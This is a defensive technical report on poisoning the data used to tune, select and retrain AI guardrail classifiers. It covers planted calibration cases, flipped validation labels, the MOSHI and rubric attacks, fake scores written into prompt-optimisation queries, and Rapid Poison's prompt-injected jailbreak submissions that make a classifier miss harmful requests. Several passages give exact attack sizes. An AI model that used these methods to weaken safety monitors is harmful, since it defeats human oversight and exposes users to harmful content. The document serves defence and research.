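*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) states that its method doesn't guarantee recall, and it lists poisoning of the calibration set as a direct threat to the method. The paper tests the method on phishing and spam, using 2,000 legitimate emails as the benign set and a 1% false-positive target. With scores from an older model, GPT-4o, an ordinary threshold caught 88.7% of the bad emails but blocked 1.5% of the legitimate ones. The conformal threshold reduced false positives to 0.1%, but recall fell to 56.4%.

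GPT-4o returned only ten different scores. A threshold can't separate emails with the same score, so it had to be set past a whole group of them, well beyond what the target required. Averaging three varied runs produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Bista and colleagues recommend rejecting a classifier whose recall is unacceptable at the target false positive rate. This is sensible, provided the company measures recall on a set of harmful examples it can trust.

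Such jumps would also help an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4, which returned 11 different scores, caught 87.5% of the bad emails at the 1% target, 72.9% at a 0.5% target and 4.0% at a 0.1% target. Bista and colleagues didn't test an attack, but the formula for p implies that adding ten emails with the highest possible score to a set of 2,000 would turn the 1% target into the 0.5% one. Adding 18 would turn it into the 0.1% one, and the filter would miss almost all the bad emails.

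#### Cleaning the benign set

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens when cases that a detector should flag end up in its calibration set by accident. In the terms used here, with n genuine benign cases and m strays, the real false positive rate is at most

α − (m / (n + 1)) × (s − α),

where s is the average share of strays that score above the threshold. If all 25 strays among 5,000 genuine cases do, the formula gives 0.5%, as in the first example. If strays score lower than genuine cases, s drops below α and false positives can rise above the target instead.

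They also measured the effect on six image datasets, with a target false positive rate of 1%. When strays made up 5% of the calibration set, the actual rate was 0.4%, and the same detector would have found almost twice as many outliers with a clean set. An attacker could control the threshold with a fifth as many examples, but the accidental strays did less harm because many scored no higher than ordinary images.

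Deleting the highest-scoring benign cases without looking at them is a poor repair, because it removes genuinely benign cases along with the strays and pushes the threshold too low. In the same experiment, it raised the false positive rate to 3.6%. Starting again with 50 randomly chosen images and checking each by hand was no better. The detector found no outliers, because at a 1% target the method needs at least 99 calibration cases before it can flag anything.

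Bashari and colleagues instead had the 50 highest-scoring cases labelled by hand and removed only the confirmed strays. The detector then found 1.79 times as many outliers as it did with the contaminated set, compared with 1.96 times as many when it used a clean set. The false positive rate stayed at 0.8%. When strays made up 1% of the set, removing them this way worked as well as using a clean set.

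Reviewing the cases above the threshold is probably the best-value defence in this area for our company. Only those cases can use up the allowance, and there are about 50 of them. If someone has planted 51 obviously harmful requests, a reviewer who reads the top 50 finds 50 of them, and the real false positive rate returns to 0.98%. The reviewer has to be someone the attacker doesn't control. The method only removes cases with wrong labels, so harmless requests that look dangerous, like the planted traffic in Polygraph, would pass. Dual-use requests might also pass if the labelling guide is vague about them.

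#### Certificates against poisoning

Other researchers have looked for thresholds that still work even if nobody finds the bad cases. Their work mostly concerns image classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one. Conformal prediction guarantees that the set includes the right label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, such as 90%.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, assume that an attacker has altered up to k calibration cases, and use the most cautious threshold that the unaltered cases could have produced. With calibration sets of 100 to 150 cases, two flipped labels cut coverage under the ordinary threshold from 89.7% to 85.9%. The cautious threshold kept coverage at 90%, but made the answers less precise, as the average prediction set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.62. The guarantee applies only to altered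 cases, not to added or deleted ones.

A guardrail operator can apply the same reasoning to planted cases. If our company fears that up to 25 of its benign cases are planted, it can set the threshold as though the 25 with the highest scores were. If the fear is correct, the real false positive rate is 1%, as intended. If nobody has planted anything, it is about 1.5%. Bashari and colleagues warn against this kind of blind deletion, and they are right that it breaks the guarantee on false positives. But a company that considers a missed weapons request much worse than a false alarm may want to exceed the guaranteed rate by an amount it has chosen.

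Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also cover added and deleted cases. They split the calibration set into groups, compute a threshold for each group and decide each label by a vote across the groups. One poisoned case can affect only the group it is in. With 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups and a coverage target of 90%, they could guarantee for over 93% of the prediction sets that four poisoned cases would not remove a label. For over 87% of the sets, they could guarantee that 15 poisoned cases would not add one.

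The two figures differ because the vote is designed to make labels harder to add than to remove. To reach 90% coverage, a label needs support from 18 of the 22 groups. Spoiling five groups can therefore remove a label that all 22 supported, while adding a label with little support requires spoiling many more.

This protection had little downside on the images, where coverage was 90.2% and the sets stayed small. Guardrails would need more data because their error targets are lower. Each group needs at least 1/α − 1 benign cases for an error rate of α, which is nine for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At 0.1%, 22 groups would need at least 21,978 benign cases.

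Taking the median of the groups' thresholds can also make an attack easier if the attacker can choose which groups the planted cases land in. Suppose our company splits its 5,000 cases into 21 groups of about 238. Ten planted cases can affect at most ten groups, so the median stays within the range of the thresholds from unaffected groups. But three planted cases are enough to control one group's threshold, and controlling 11 groups is enough to control the median. An attacker who can steer cases into particular groups therefore needs 33 planted cases, fewer than the 51 needed without the split. Scholten and Günnemann assign each case to a group using a calculation on its content. A company that copies them should keep that calculation secret so that outsiders can't write cases that land in particular groups.

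### The choice of benign set

A threshold can also move a long way when every label is correct and nobody is attacking, because adding easy benign cases lowers it. If our company adds 5,000 trivial questions to its 5,000 genuine ones, the number of benign questions the guardrail may block doubles to 100. The trivial questions all score below the threshold, so the guardrail blocks 2% of genuine requests instead of 1%. A benign set made up mostly of tidy, innocent questions has the same effect.

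*Beyond AUROC* took its curated prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written for training chatbots. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of these prompts, MTK wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. The Dolly prompts scored lower than the real ones, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. Other detectors also flagged too many prompts. With thresholds set on Dolly, the false-positive rate on WildChat exceeded the target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

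Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to roughly 5% but lowered recall. On Llama 2, MTK's average recall across 12 families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher recall was never achievable at a 5% false positive rate on real traffic. A vendor's recall figure therefore means little without knowing where the benign prompts used to set the threshold came from.

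Even with real conversations, the threshold depends on which collection is used. Karne's thresholds from WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. To flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts, Karne had to raise the thresholds until they flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. At these higher thresholds, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 270 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered when asked softly, up from 162, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245. Bista and colleagues found a milder effect with email, where a threshold set to block 1% of legitimate messages from one archive blocked 2.1% of those from another.

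An insider can weaken a guardrail without falsifying any labels by changing which benign dataset is used to set the threshold. Moving from WildChat to LMSYS has about the same effect on the threshold as planting 50 to 80 top-scoring prompts in a set of 10,000. The change would look legitimate in a review, since both datasets are well known and either could be the better match for the company's users. A reviewer can judge it only by measuring how far the threshold moved and how much recall changed on the same harmful set. Tracing a shift to its source is a separate task, and it is much easier if the company has recorded where every case came from.

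A curated benign set is hard for outsiders to poison, but it tends to put the threshold in the wrong place for real traffic. Sampling the company's own traffic puts it in roughly the right place, but lets anyone with an account contribute cases. For most companies the traffic sample is probably still the better starting point, with a limit on how many cases any one account can supply and a trusted person reading everything that scores above the threshold. The curated set can then serve as a check. If its threshold used to be slightly below the one from live traffic and is suddenly far below it, either the users have changed or someone has been adding cases to the sample.

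## Choosing between versions: validation cases, labels and graders

Once each candidate has a threshold, the company runs every candidate on the validation set and keeps the one with the best score. The candidates may be different classifiers, one classifier saved at several points in its training, or several wordings of a written policy. A script often makes the choice by comparing one score per candidate.

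Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, show how much can depend on that number. They trained safety classifiers to reason before giving a verdict, using examples written by larger "teacher" models. Four teachers, three smaller models, three kinds of example and four learning rates made 144 combinations. The researchers cut these to 36 by checking them on their own cases, then chose the winner by its average F1 score on two public datasets, ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked cases that are harmful.

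Anyone able to edit the researchers' copies of those two datasets could have changed which of the 36 classifiers won. The new winner would still have been a classifier the researchers had trained on clean data, so inspecting its training data or internals would reveal nothing wrong, even though a better classifier had lost.

When a company compares two versions by accuracy, only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. An attacker therefore has to do more work to overturn a larger lead. Ferrao and colleagues also compared six setups of Llama 3.1 8B. The best scored 0.750 and the runner-up 0.687, while three of the others scored between 0.668 and 0.670. Altering a few cases could probably reorder those three, but changing the winner would take many more.

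### MOSHI, an attack on model selection

Earlier research on poisoning and model settings usually assumed the validation set was safe. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), for example, the attacker corrupts training data while the defender chooses settings on a trusted validation set. *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) instead presents an attack, MOSHI (for "model selection hijacking"), that changes only the validation set. The attacker can read the training data but can't change it or the selection code, which still picks the candidate with the lowest validation loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A shorter account by Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, appeared at the ESANN conference in April 2026.

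The attacker begins by choosing a property that the winner should have, which Petrucci and colleagues call the hijack metric. They tried four: high error on unseen data, slow responses (latency), high energy use in a chip simulator, and a large number of active neurons, which tends to go with energy use. Each candidate then gets a weight

w = (m_max − m) / (m_max − m_min),

where m is the candidate's value on the hijack metric, and m_max and m_min are the highest and lowest values among all candidates. The candidate that the attacker wants has a weight of 0, and the least wanted has a weight of 1.

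Next, the attacker trains a generative model to produce validation cases that resemble the originals and increase the average, over all candidates, of w times the candidate's loss on the generated cases. Raising the wanted candidate's loss doesn't increase this average, so the training favors cases that the other candidates get badly wrong. But the formula doesn't keep the wanted candidate's own loss low. The attack relies on that loss rising less than the others, which may be one reason it sometimes fails.

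In the white-box setting, the attacker has the trained candidates. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only their designs, trains copies on the same training data and hopes that cases which mislead the copies will also mislead the originals. Petrucci and colleagues tested both attacks on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST, 180 candidates), objects in small photos (CIFAR-10, 42 candidates) and spoken words (Speech Commands, 16 candidates).

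When the attack replaced the whole validation set, it moved the choice in the intended direction 75.42% of the time on average. Petrucci and colleagues report an average 88.30% drop in the ability to generalise, an 83.33% increase in latency and an increase in energy use of up to 105.85%. The table gives the results behind those averages. Each figure is the value for the model chosen on poisoned data divided by the value for the model chosen on clean data, so the attack worked where the ratio is above 1 and backfired where it is below 1.

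| Task | Setting | Error (loss) | Latency | Simulated energy | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White-box | 21.27 | 3.82 | 1.24 | 6.29 |
| MNIST | Black-box | 21.27 | 3.82 | 1.24 | 6.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-box | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Speech Commands | White-box | 4.14 | 0.80 | not measured | 0.63 |
| Speech Commands | Black-box | 2.32 | 0.80 | not measured | 0.81 |

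MNIST accounts for most of the headline averages. The six latency ratios average 1.83, which gives the 83% increase, but the four from the other two tasks average 0.84, so the attack made the chosen models faster on average on those tasks. The energy figure combines simulated energy, up 12.65% on average, with the number of active neurons, up 167.98%. On CIFAR-10, simulated energy rose by about 1%. Only the attack on accuracy worked in every row.

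A quick test on clean data would probably have exposed even the MNIST attack. It installed the same model whichever metric it targeted, so the slow model also had 21 times the normal loss. This is hard to reconcile with Pajola and colleagues' description of the effect on classification performance as negligible except when accuracy was the target.

Petrucci and colleagues also mixed real and generated cases, with the generated share ranging from 10% to 100%. Replacing the whole validation set had no clear advantage over replacing part of it. This makes defense harder, because few attackers could replace a whole set unnoticed. On Speech Commands the results were erratic, and when the attacker wanted more active neurons, the selected model often had far fewer. The generated cases barely resembled real digits, photos or recordings, so a person who opened the files would have noticed. A filter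 for unusual inputs might also catch them, but the researchers didn't test one.

All of these experiments used small vision and speech models, and the attacker wanted worse accuracy, slower responses or higher energy use. None involved a safety classifier or an attempt to let harmful requests through. The hijack metric could in principle be the share of some kind of harmful request that each candidate misses. But an attacker who wanted to weaken a guardrail probably wouldn't need a generator. They could collect ordinary, correctly labeled prompts, find out which ones the stronger candidates get wrong and submit only those.

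### Eight changed labels

An attacker who can edit labels needs even fewer changes. Suppose version A of a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 validation cases right and version B gets 915. The attacker finds eight cases that only A gets right and switches their labels from "harmful" to "benign" or the other way round. A's score drops to 922. B had given the opposite answer on all eight, so its score rises to 923 and it wins.

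Each switched label narrows the gap by two, so overturning a lead of g cases takes switching just over g/2 labels. Deleting a case that only A gets right narrows the gap by one, so the attacker would have to delete 16.

Careless labelling does far less damage than deliberate mislabelling, which can erase A's lead with eight chosen errors. If a share p of the labels is wrong at random, the expected lead is the original lead multiplied by (1 − 2p), so even hundreds of random errors wouldn't be expected to erase it. With 33 random errors among the 1,000 labels, A would still lead by about 14 cases on average, because most of the errors would fall on cases where the two versions agree.

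The attacker's choice of cases also determines which protection the company loses. If all eight are harmful requests in coded language, B is the version that lets such requests through, and the new labels count this as correct. The damage to A can be larger if the company compares versions at the same false positive rate, because the eight relabelled requests then raise A's threshold, as planted benign cases do.

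Checking a random tenth of the labels would find at least one of the eight altered ones only 57% of the time, and a reviewer might attribute a single odd label to carelessness. Rereading every case on which the two finalists disagree works better. A was wrong on 70 cases and B on 85, so they disagree on at most 155, including all eight altered cases. The check takes about an afternoon, and the reviewer should be someone who doesn't write the policy.

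### Wrong labels that nobody planted

Validation sets contain many wrong labels even without an attack. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had five paid workers check each flagged case. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, about 6% were wrong, and a closer review by experts suggested the figure was nearer 20%.

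When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the wrong labels they had identified in ImageNet, the ranking of models barely changed, as the arithmetic for random errors predicts. But the errors weren't entirely random. On the mislabelled photos alone, the model that ranked first of 34 by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first. Some models had learned to reproduce the labellers' typical mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled photos rose from about 3% to 9%, the smaller of two popular models would be the better choice, but the larger one would still rank higher by the original labels.

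Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photos. Among the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of apparent errors were on images that two AI judges considered mislabelled. If a third of A's 70 errors were on mislabelled cases, that would be about 23 errors, more than A's lead over B. Badly written questions can also affect rankings. When *BenchMarker* (2026) removed them from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, some of the ten language models it compared moved by up to two places.

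Mistakes also spread from one dataset to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced many wrong labels to older datasets that later benchmarks had copied without checking. Its method flags a question when the pattern of models' answers to it looks wrong. Of the questions flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. An attacker could exploit this copying by altering a popular source dataset and waiting for others to reuse it.

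#### Why safety labels are easier to dispute

Safety labels are harder to settle than photo labels. Ferrao and colleagues took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, that were hard for a set of classifiers to label, and had six students relabel them without seeing the original answers. The new label contradicted the old one for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among prompts written to fool a classifier, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful. The students could also be wrong, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Still, a classifier trained on their labels scored slightly better on other datasets than one trained on the original labels, 0.811 against 0.800.

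These cases were deliberately borderline, so the error rate for a whole dataset should be lower. But two good versions of a classifier disagree mostly about borderline cases, which are the ones an attacker would relabel. Someone who relabelled eight of them could defend every change as an honest judgement.

Using several AI labellers helps only in part. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail benchmark in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, using three models from different companies to label 32,460 cases as safe or unsafe and to name the type of harm. All three agreed on 20,133 cases, and people settled the other 12,327. This focuses human effort on disagreements, but a harmful case that all three models mislabel in the same way never reaches a person.

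The result also depends on who does the correcting. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a test set in which people had chosen the better of two answers. One AI model confirmed 191 wrong labels. At least two of three models agreed on only 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong, so whoever picks the auditor can change the number of corrections by a factor of five.

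Guardrail developers sometimes audit the test cases that their own products failed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the developer Astroware AI, reports that the smaller of its two classifiers missed an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven public benchmarks. After reviewing the misses, it concludes that most of the apparent ones are mislabelled prompts. That may well be right, since these datasets are noisy. But each such finding raises the product's measured recall, and nobody applies the same scrutiny to the harmful prompts that it caught. Our company would be safer if an outsider reviewed a mixture of passes and failures without knowing which were which.

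### Graders and their instructions

Many cases have no fixed answer because they test whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. To judge the reply, the company relies on a grader, usually a language model following written instructions called a rubric. Unlike a changed label, which affects one case, a changed rubric can affect every verdict, including those on future replies.

Graders make mistakes even with a rubric nobody has tampered with. Ferrao and colleagues used a grader to decide whether a classifier had misunderstood what a user wanted. On 100 examples, it agreed with an expert 74% of the time, compared with 80% agreement between the expert and a second person. They had picked this grader over another model because it led to a better classifier on their validation set. If a company chose its grader this way, someone who altered the validation set could affect the choice of grader as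 well as the classifier.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt a grader by editing only its rubric. The grader compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Its owner checks each new rubric on a benchmark with known answers, then uses the grader on other data (the target), where the owner can't check the results. The attacker wants a rubric that passes the check but makes the grader give wrong verdicts on the target.

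Their method takes small samples from both datasets. It collects the grader's real mistakes from the benchmark sample, along with correct verdicts from the target sample that it marks as mistakes. A language model, which isn't told that some of the mistakes are false, then rewrites the rubric to fix them all. After several rounds, the attacker discards every rubric that does worse than the original on the benchmark and, from the rest, keeps the one that worsens the grader's verdicts most on the target.

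The table shows the largest effect they found, in a comparison of how harmless the replies were. They developed the rubric with Qwen3-14B as the grader, then gave the same text to two other models. Choosing at random would score about 50%.

| Grader | Benchmark accuracy, before and after | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.7%, 68.2% | 82.2%, 60.5% |
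| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8%, 68.9% | 73.1%, 54.3% |

With the edited rubric, every grader scored higher on the benchmark but fell much closer to chance on the target. Human and AI reviewers who compared the rubrics without knowing their origin tended to prefer the edited one, so reading the text didn't reveal the problem. The attack was much weaker on another pair of harmlessness datasets, where Qwen3-14B's target accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.7%.

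Ding and colleagues tried three defences. Showing the grader some correctly judged examples reduced the largest drop from 27.9 points to 25.3. A majority vote of three graders reduced it to 25.7. Voting offers little protection because graders that follow the same bad rubric tend to make the same mistakes. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark made no difference to the largest drop, although it roughly halved the drop in one test of helpfulness.

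The damage also carried over to models trained on the grader's verdicts. In one comparison, an independent judge preferred the model trained with the bad rubric over one trained with the original only 23.9% of the time. However, in the harmlessness example that Ding and colleagues describe in detail, the bad rubric rewarded refusals and the trained model became too cautious. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can make a grader unreliable where nobody checks it, but not that a particular guardrail would let more through. The lesson for our company is to test a new rubric against human verdicts on a sample of the replies the grader will actually judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on graders, likewise concludes that benchmark scores aren't enough to show that a grader is reliable, and that companies should protect its rubric and labelling process as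 security-critical.

### Policies that a model rewrites

A company can also have a model write a policy. In automatic prompt optimisation, one model answers a batch of queries using the current instructions, a scoring system rates the answers, and an optimiser (the same model or another one) uses the results to rewrite the instructions. This resembles the golden-set method for written policies, except that no expert reads the disagreements before the text changes.

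Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, attacked this process using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in both roles. The optimiser had 50 rounds to make a chatbot's system prompt more helpful. After each round, the researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of 300 separate harmful requests that the chatbot complied with. The rate was about 7% at the start. The table gives the highest rate in any round, which is a cautious measure of the risk but may make the attacks look stronger than the final prompt's rate would.

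| What the attacker did | Highest attack success rate | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied harmful queries | 5% | −2 |
| Replaced helpfulness scores with harmfulness scores | 54% | 48 |
| Wrote fake scores into the queries | 30% | 23 |
| The same, with 10% of queries poisoned | 18% | 10 |
| Wrote fake scores, but the system marked where each query began and ended | 15% | 7 |

Harmful queries alone did no damage, because the optimiser responded to them by adding safety instructions. Tampering with the scores was far more effective. The optimiser was still instructed to improve helpfulness, but it followed the altered scores instead. A second optimiser that works differently was nearly as vulnerable, with a rise of 45 points.

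An attacker can write fake scores into the queries, which the optimiser then processes as feedback. This requires no access to the scoring system, so an ordinary user could do it if the company optimises on customer traffic. Marking the boundaries of each query removed most but not all of the effect, with almost no downside.

A badly chosen score can also be dangerous, even if nobody has tampered with it. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers for correctness instead of helpfulness, harmful queries alone raised the attack success rate by 18 points, and fake scores raised it by 48. The helpfulness score had apparently rewarded safe behaviour too, which protected the system by chance.

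These experiments changed a chatbot's instructions, not a guardrail's policy. But if an optimiser revised our company's policy using labelled cases, the labels would serve as the scores, and a relabelled case would give the optimiser false feedback. The company should at least have a person read each new version of the policy before it is compared with the others, and clearly separate user text from labels and scores.

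### Harmful cases in tests for overblocking

Companies that worry about false alarms often use a benign test set of prompts that look unsafe but are fine, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A harmful request mislabelled as benign does more damage here than in most files, because every prompt in the set is supposed to get through. Each time the guardrail correctly blocks that request, the test counts a mistake.

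An overblocking test might contain 250 prompts, ten of which are actually harmful, and require a new version to allow at least 95% of them. A careful version that blocks all ten harmful prompts and five harmless ones allows 94% and fails. A looser version that blocks only two harmful prompts and eight harmless ones allows 96% and passes, although it makes more mistakes of both kinds. A perfect policy would allow 96%, so if the company raised the requirement to 97%, only versions that let harmful prompts through could meet it.

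With a written policy, the loss can spread well beyond the ten prompts. An editor who sees ten "wrongly blocked" requests will look for what they have in common and write an exception for it. If an attacker chose ten requests that share an excuse, such as a claimed profession, the exception may cover everyone who uses that excuse.

Such cases can enter a test by accident. OR-Bench, a public overblocking benchmark, has a language model write toxic prompts and then rewrite them as safe ones that still sound alarming. According to *aiXamine* (2025), three AI judges vote on each rewritten prompt, and it goes into the benchmark if a majority considers it safe. Otherwise, a different model answers the prompt, which still goes in if the judges find the answer safe. This second check keeps harmless prompts that the judges were too cautious about, but it could also let in a harmful request if the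 model gave a vague or incompetent answer. OKTest, a smaller benchmark of 350 prompts, relied on people to check that each question was harmless.

The usual safeguard is to run a set of harmful prompts alongside the harmless ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts to contrast with its 250 harmless ones, and OR-Bench, which has a companion set of 600 toxic prompts. A policy version that allows everything will do badly on these sets, but a narrow exception may still go unnoticed if all the prompts in them are openly harmful.

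Pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones makes a narrow exception easier to see. HaloGuard 1.0's training data pairs each kind of harmful request with a harmless counterpart that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. Our company could do the reverse for its overblocking test by writing a harmful twin for every prompt. The test would then show when a new exception lets both twins through. If a labeller can't write a twin that is clearly more harmful than the original, the original is probably mislabelled.

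## Turning user reports and new jailbreaks into data

A guardrail's test suite starts going out of date on the day of release, because attackers invent new jailbreaks and users ask harmless questions that the company didn't anticipate. Operators therefore collect new cases from live use. In ATLAS, MITRE advises them to add observed failures to their evaluation datasets and, where appropriate, to turn failures that red-teamers confirm into regression tests. Similarly, Google told the Daily Dot that feedback from Gmail users helps its spam filter adapt quickly to new tactics.

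The advice is sound, but it means strangers write some of the company's data. To place a case in the harmful set, they only need a jailbreak that works, because the company is looking for those. The company may then use the case for training, tuning or both. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on training.

### How Rapid Response works

Rapid Response is a method for blocking a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only one or a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. The operator first catches a successful jailbreak, usually by checking the chatbot's answers after the fact. A language model (the generator) then summarises the trick and writes many variants of it with different harmful goals. The operator retrains the safety classifier on these variants and on ordinary harmless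 prompts.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six kinds of jailbreak, with about 1,000 variants of each. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified attacks, such as the same trick in a different code, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers filled the training set with copies of the original examples instead, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

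Some variants were mislabeled even without an attacker. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had become a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. The pipeline still labels such a prompt unsafe because it labels variants by their origin rather than their content. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might exploit it.

### Eighteen submissions out of 900

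Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found two such ways, which they presented in *Rapid Poison* at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They report that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards it introduced in 2025 for its more capable models.

The attacker in their experiments can submit jailbreaks with any wording, as long as each one is still harmful and still pursues its original goal, but can't alter the harmless training prompts or any labels. Each poisoned submission is a working jailbreak that also contains a prompt injection, which is text that a model should only process but instead follows as an instruction. The submission behaves like any other jailbreak when the operator tests it. But when the generator reads it, the hidden instructions make the generator write text of the attacker's choosing instead of variants of the jailbreak, and the pipeline labels that text unsafe.

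Checking whether submissions are real jailbreaks doesn't filter out poisoned ones. An AI judge rated 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

The training set had 6,000 cases, half of them harmless WildChat prompts and half variants of submitted jailbreaks. For each of three kinds of jailbreak, the generator turned 300 submissions into 1,000 variants, so each submission became 3.33 training cases on average. To poison 1% of the training set, or 60 cases, the attacker needed 18 submissions. That is 2% of all 900 submissions, or 6% of those for the one kind of jailbreak the attacker used. The true poisoning rate was somewhat below 1%, because the generator didn't always follow the attacker's instructions.

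This amplification gets stronger when the operator has fewer genuine examples. When Peng and colleagues had one example of each jailbreak, each example produced about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 training cases, so a single poisoned submission could have controlled about 8% of the training set. Huang and colleagues write that one submission can grow into hundreds of poisoned cases, which doesn't match their own experiment but would match this one. Nobody has tested the attack with only one example per jailbreak. However, Rapid Response is meant for new techniques, and the person who invents a technique can also be the first to submit it.

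An operator can cause a milder version of the problem in its tuning data without an attacker. Suppose our company's classifier catches 450 of 500 harmful cases. The company then adds 500 variants of a jailbreak it has just fixed, and the classifier catches 495 of them. Measured recall rises from 90% to 94.5%, although the classifier is no better at catching the original cases. Weighting each family of variants as a single case would avoid this.

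### False alarms on chosen topics

The first attack makes the classifier block harmless requests that share some feature. The attacker gets the generator to output harmless prompts with that feature, and the classifier learns to treat the feature as a sign of danger. The table shows the results for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, at the 1% poisoning rate.

| Feature that the attacker chose | Harmless requests with it that the classifier blocked |
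|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, JSON, HTML or YAML format | 100% |
| Plain-text exam questions | 91% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |
| The name "ChatGPT" | 95% to 98% |

Without poisoning, the classifier blocked almost none of the exam questions. After the format attacks, it also blocked 85% to 100% of the questions in the chosen format from a second, harder exam that the attacker hadn't used.

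Most attacks were narrow. After the subject attacks, the classifier blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on other subjects, although the econometrics attack also affected related fields such as machine learning. After the multiple-choice attack, it blocked 22% of the same questions in plain text. The name attack's effect on other names depended on how the operator trained the classifier, which the attacker can't control. In one setup, an attack on "ChatGPT" led the classifier to block under 12% of harmless questions about Claude or Gemini, while in another, an attack on "Gemini" led it to block about half of the questions about ChatGPT or Claude.

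A narrow attack is hard to detect with an ordinary set of benign prompts. The classifiers with poisoned names still blocked under 1% of general WildChat prompts. If one chat in 500 mentions the chosen name, blocking every such chat adds only 0.2 percentage points to the false positive rate.

Huang and colleagues also targeted everyday requests in general. They report a false positive rate of up to 88% at 1% poisoning in their summary, but 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning in their comparison of four collections of prompts, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The strongest results required the prompt injection. When submissions only mentioned a product's name, without hidden instructions, the false positive rate for that name was 6% to 9.5%.

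### How a missing concept comes to mean "safe"

The second attack, which Huang and colleagues call the Omission Attack, makes the classifier miss harmful requests. It works even though the attacker can only add examples labelled unsafe, which ought to make a classifier stricter. The attacker picks a concept, takes harmless prompts that mention it, removes the mentions, and gets the generator to output what remains. The training set then contains ordinary-looking prompts that lack the concept and are labelled unsafe. Afterwards, adding the concept to a harmful request makes the classifier likely to let it through.

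Oddly, this works even though the concept was probably absent from the unsafe examples before the attack too. The classifier didn't need the concept then, because jailbreaks differ from everyday chats in many other ways. The poisoned examples look just like everyday chats, so those other signs no longer help. One remaining difference is that the concept sometimes appears in safe prompts but never in the similar unsafe ones.

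A clerk learning to spot fraudulent letters might be shown some ordinary letters marked as fraud, all with the letterhead cut off, and other ordinary letters marked as genuine, a few of which have a letterhead. The clerk may conclude that a letterhead is a sign that a letter is genuine, and then accept a fraudulent letter that has one.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. The attack can work even when the concept is rare in the operator's own data. Huang and colleagues' attack worked with Harry Potter, though at most three training conversations mentioned him. The classifier had presumably learned who Harry Potter is, and that people mostly mention him in harmless contexts, from the much larger body of text Meta first trained it on.

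With 1% poisoning, the attack based on requests for help with an AI image tool made the classifier miss 96 of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers substituted an AI tool that the attack had never used, the classifier missed 98%. The Harry Potter attack made it miss 87%, compared with 6% for a classifier trained without poisoning. The attack based on a third concept, natural-sounding writing, made it miss 73% with a short phrase and 98% with a longer paraphrase.

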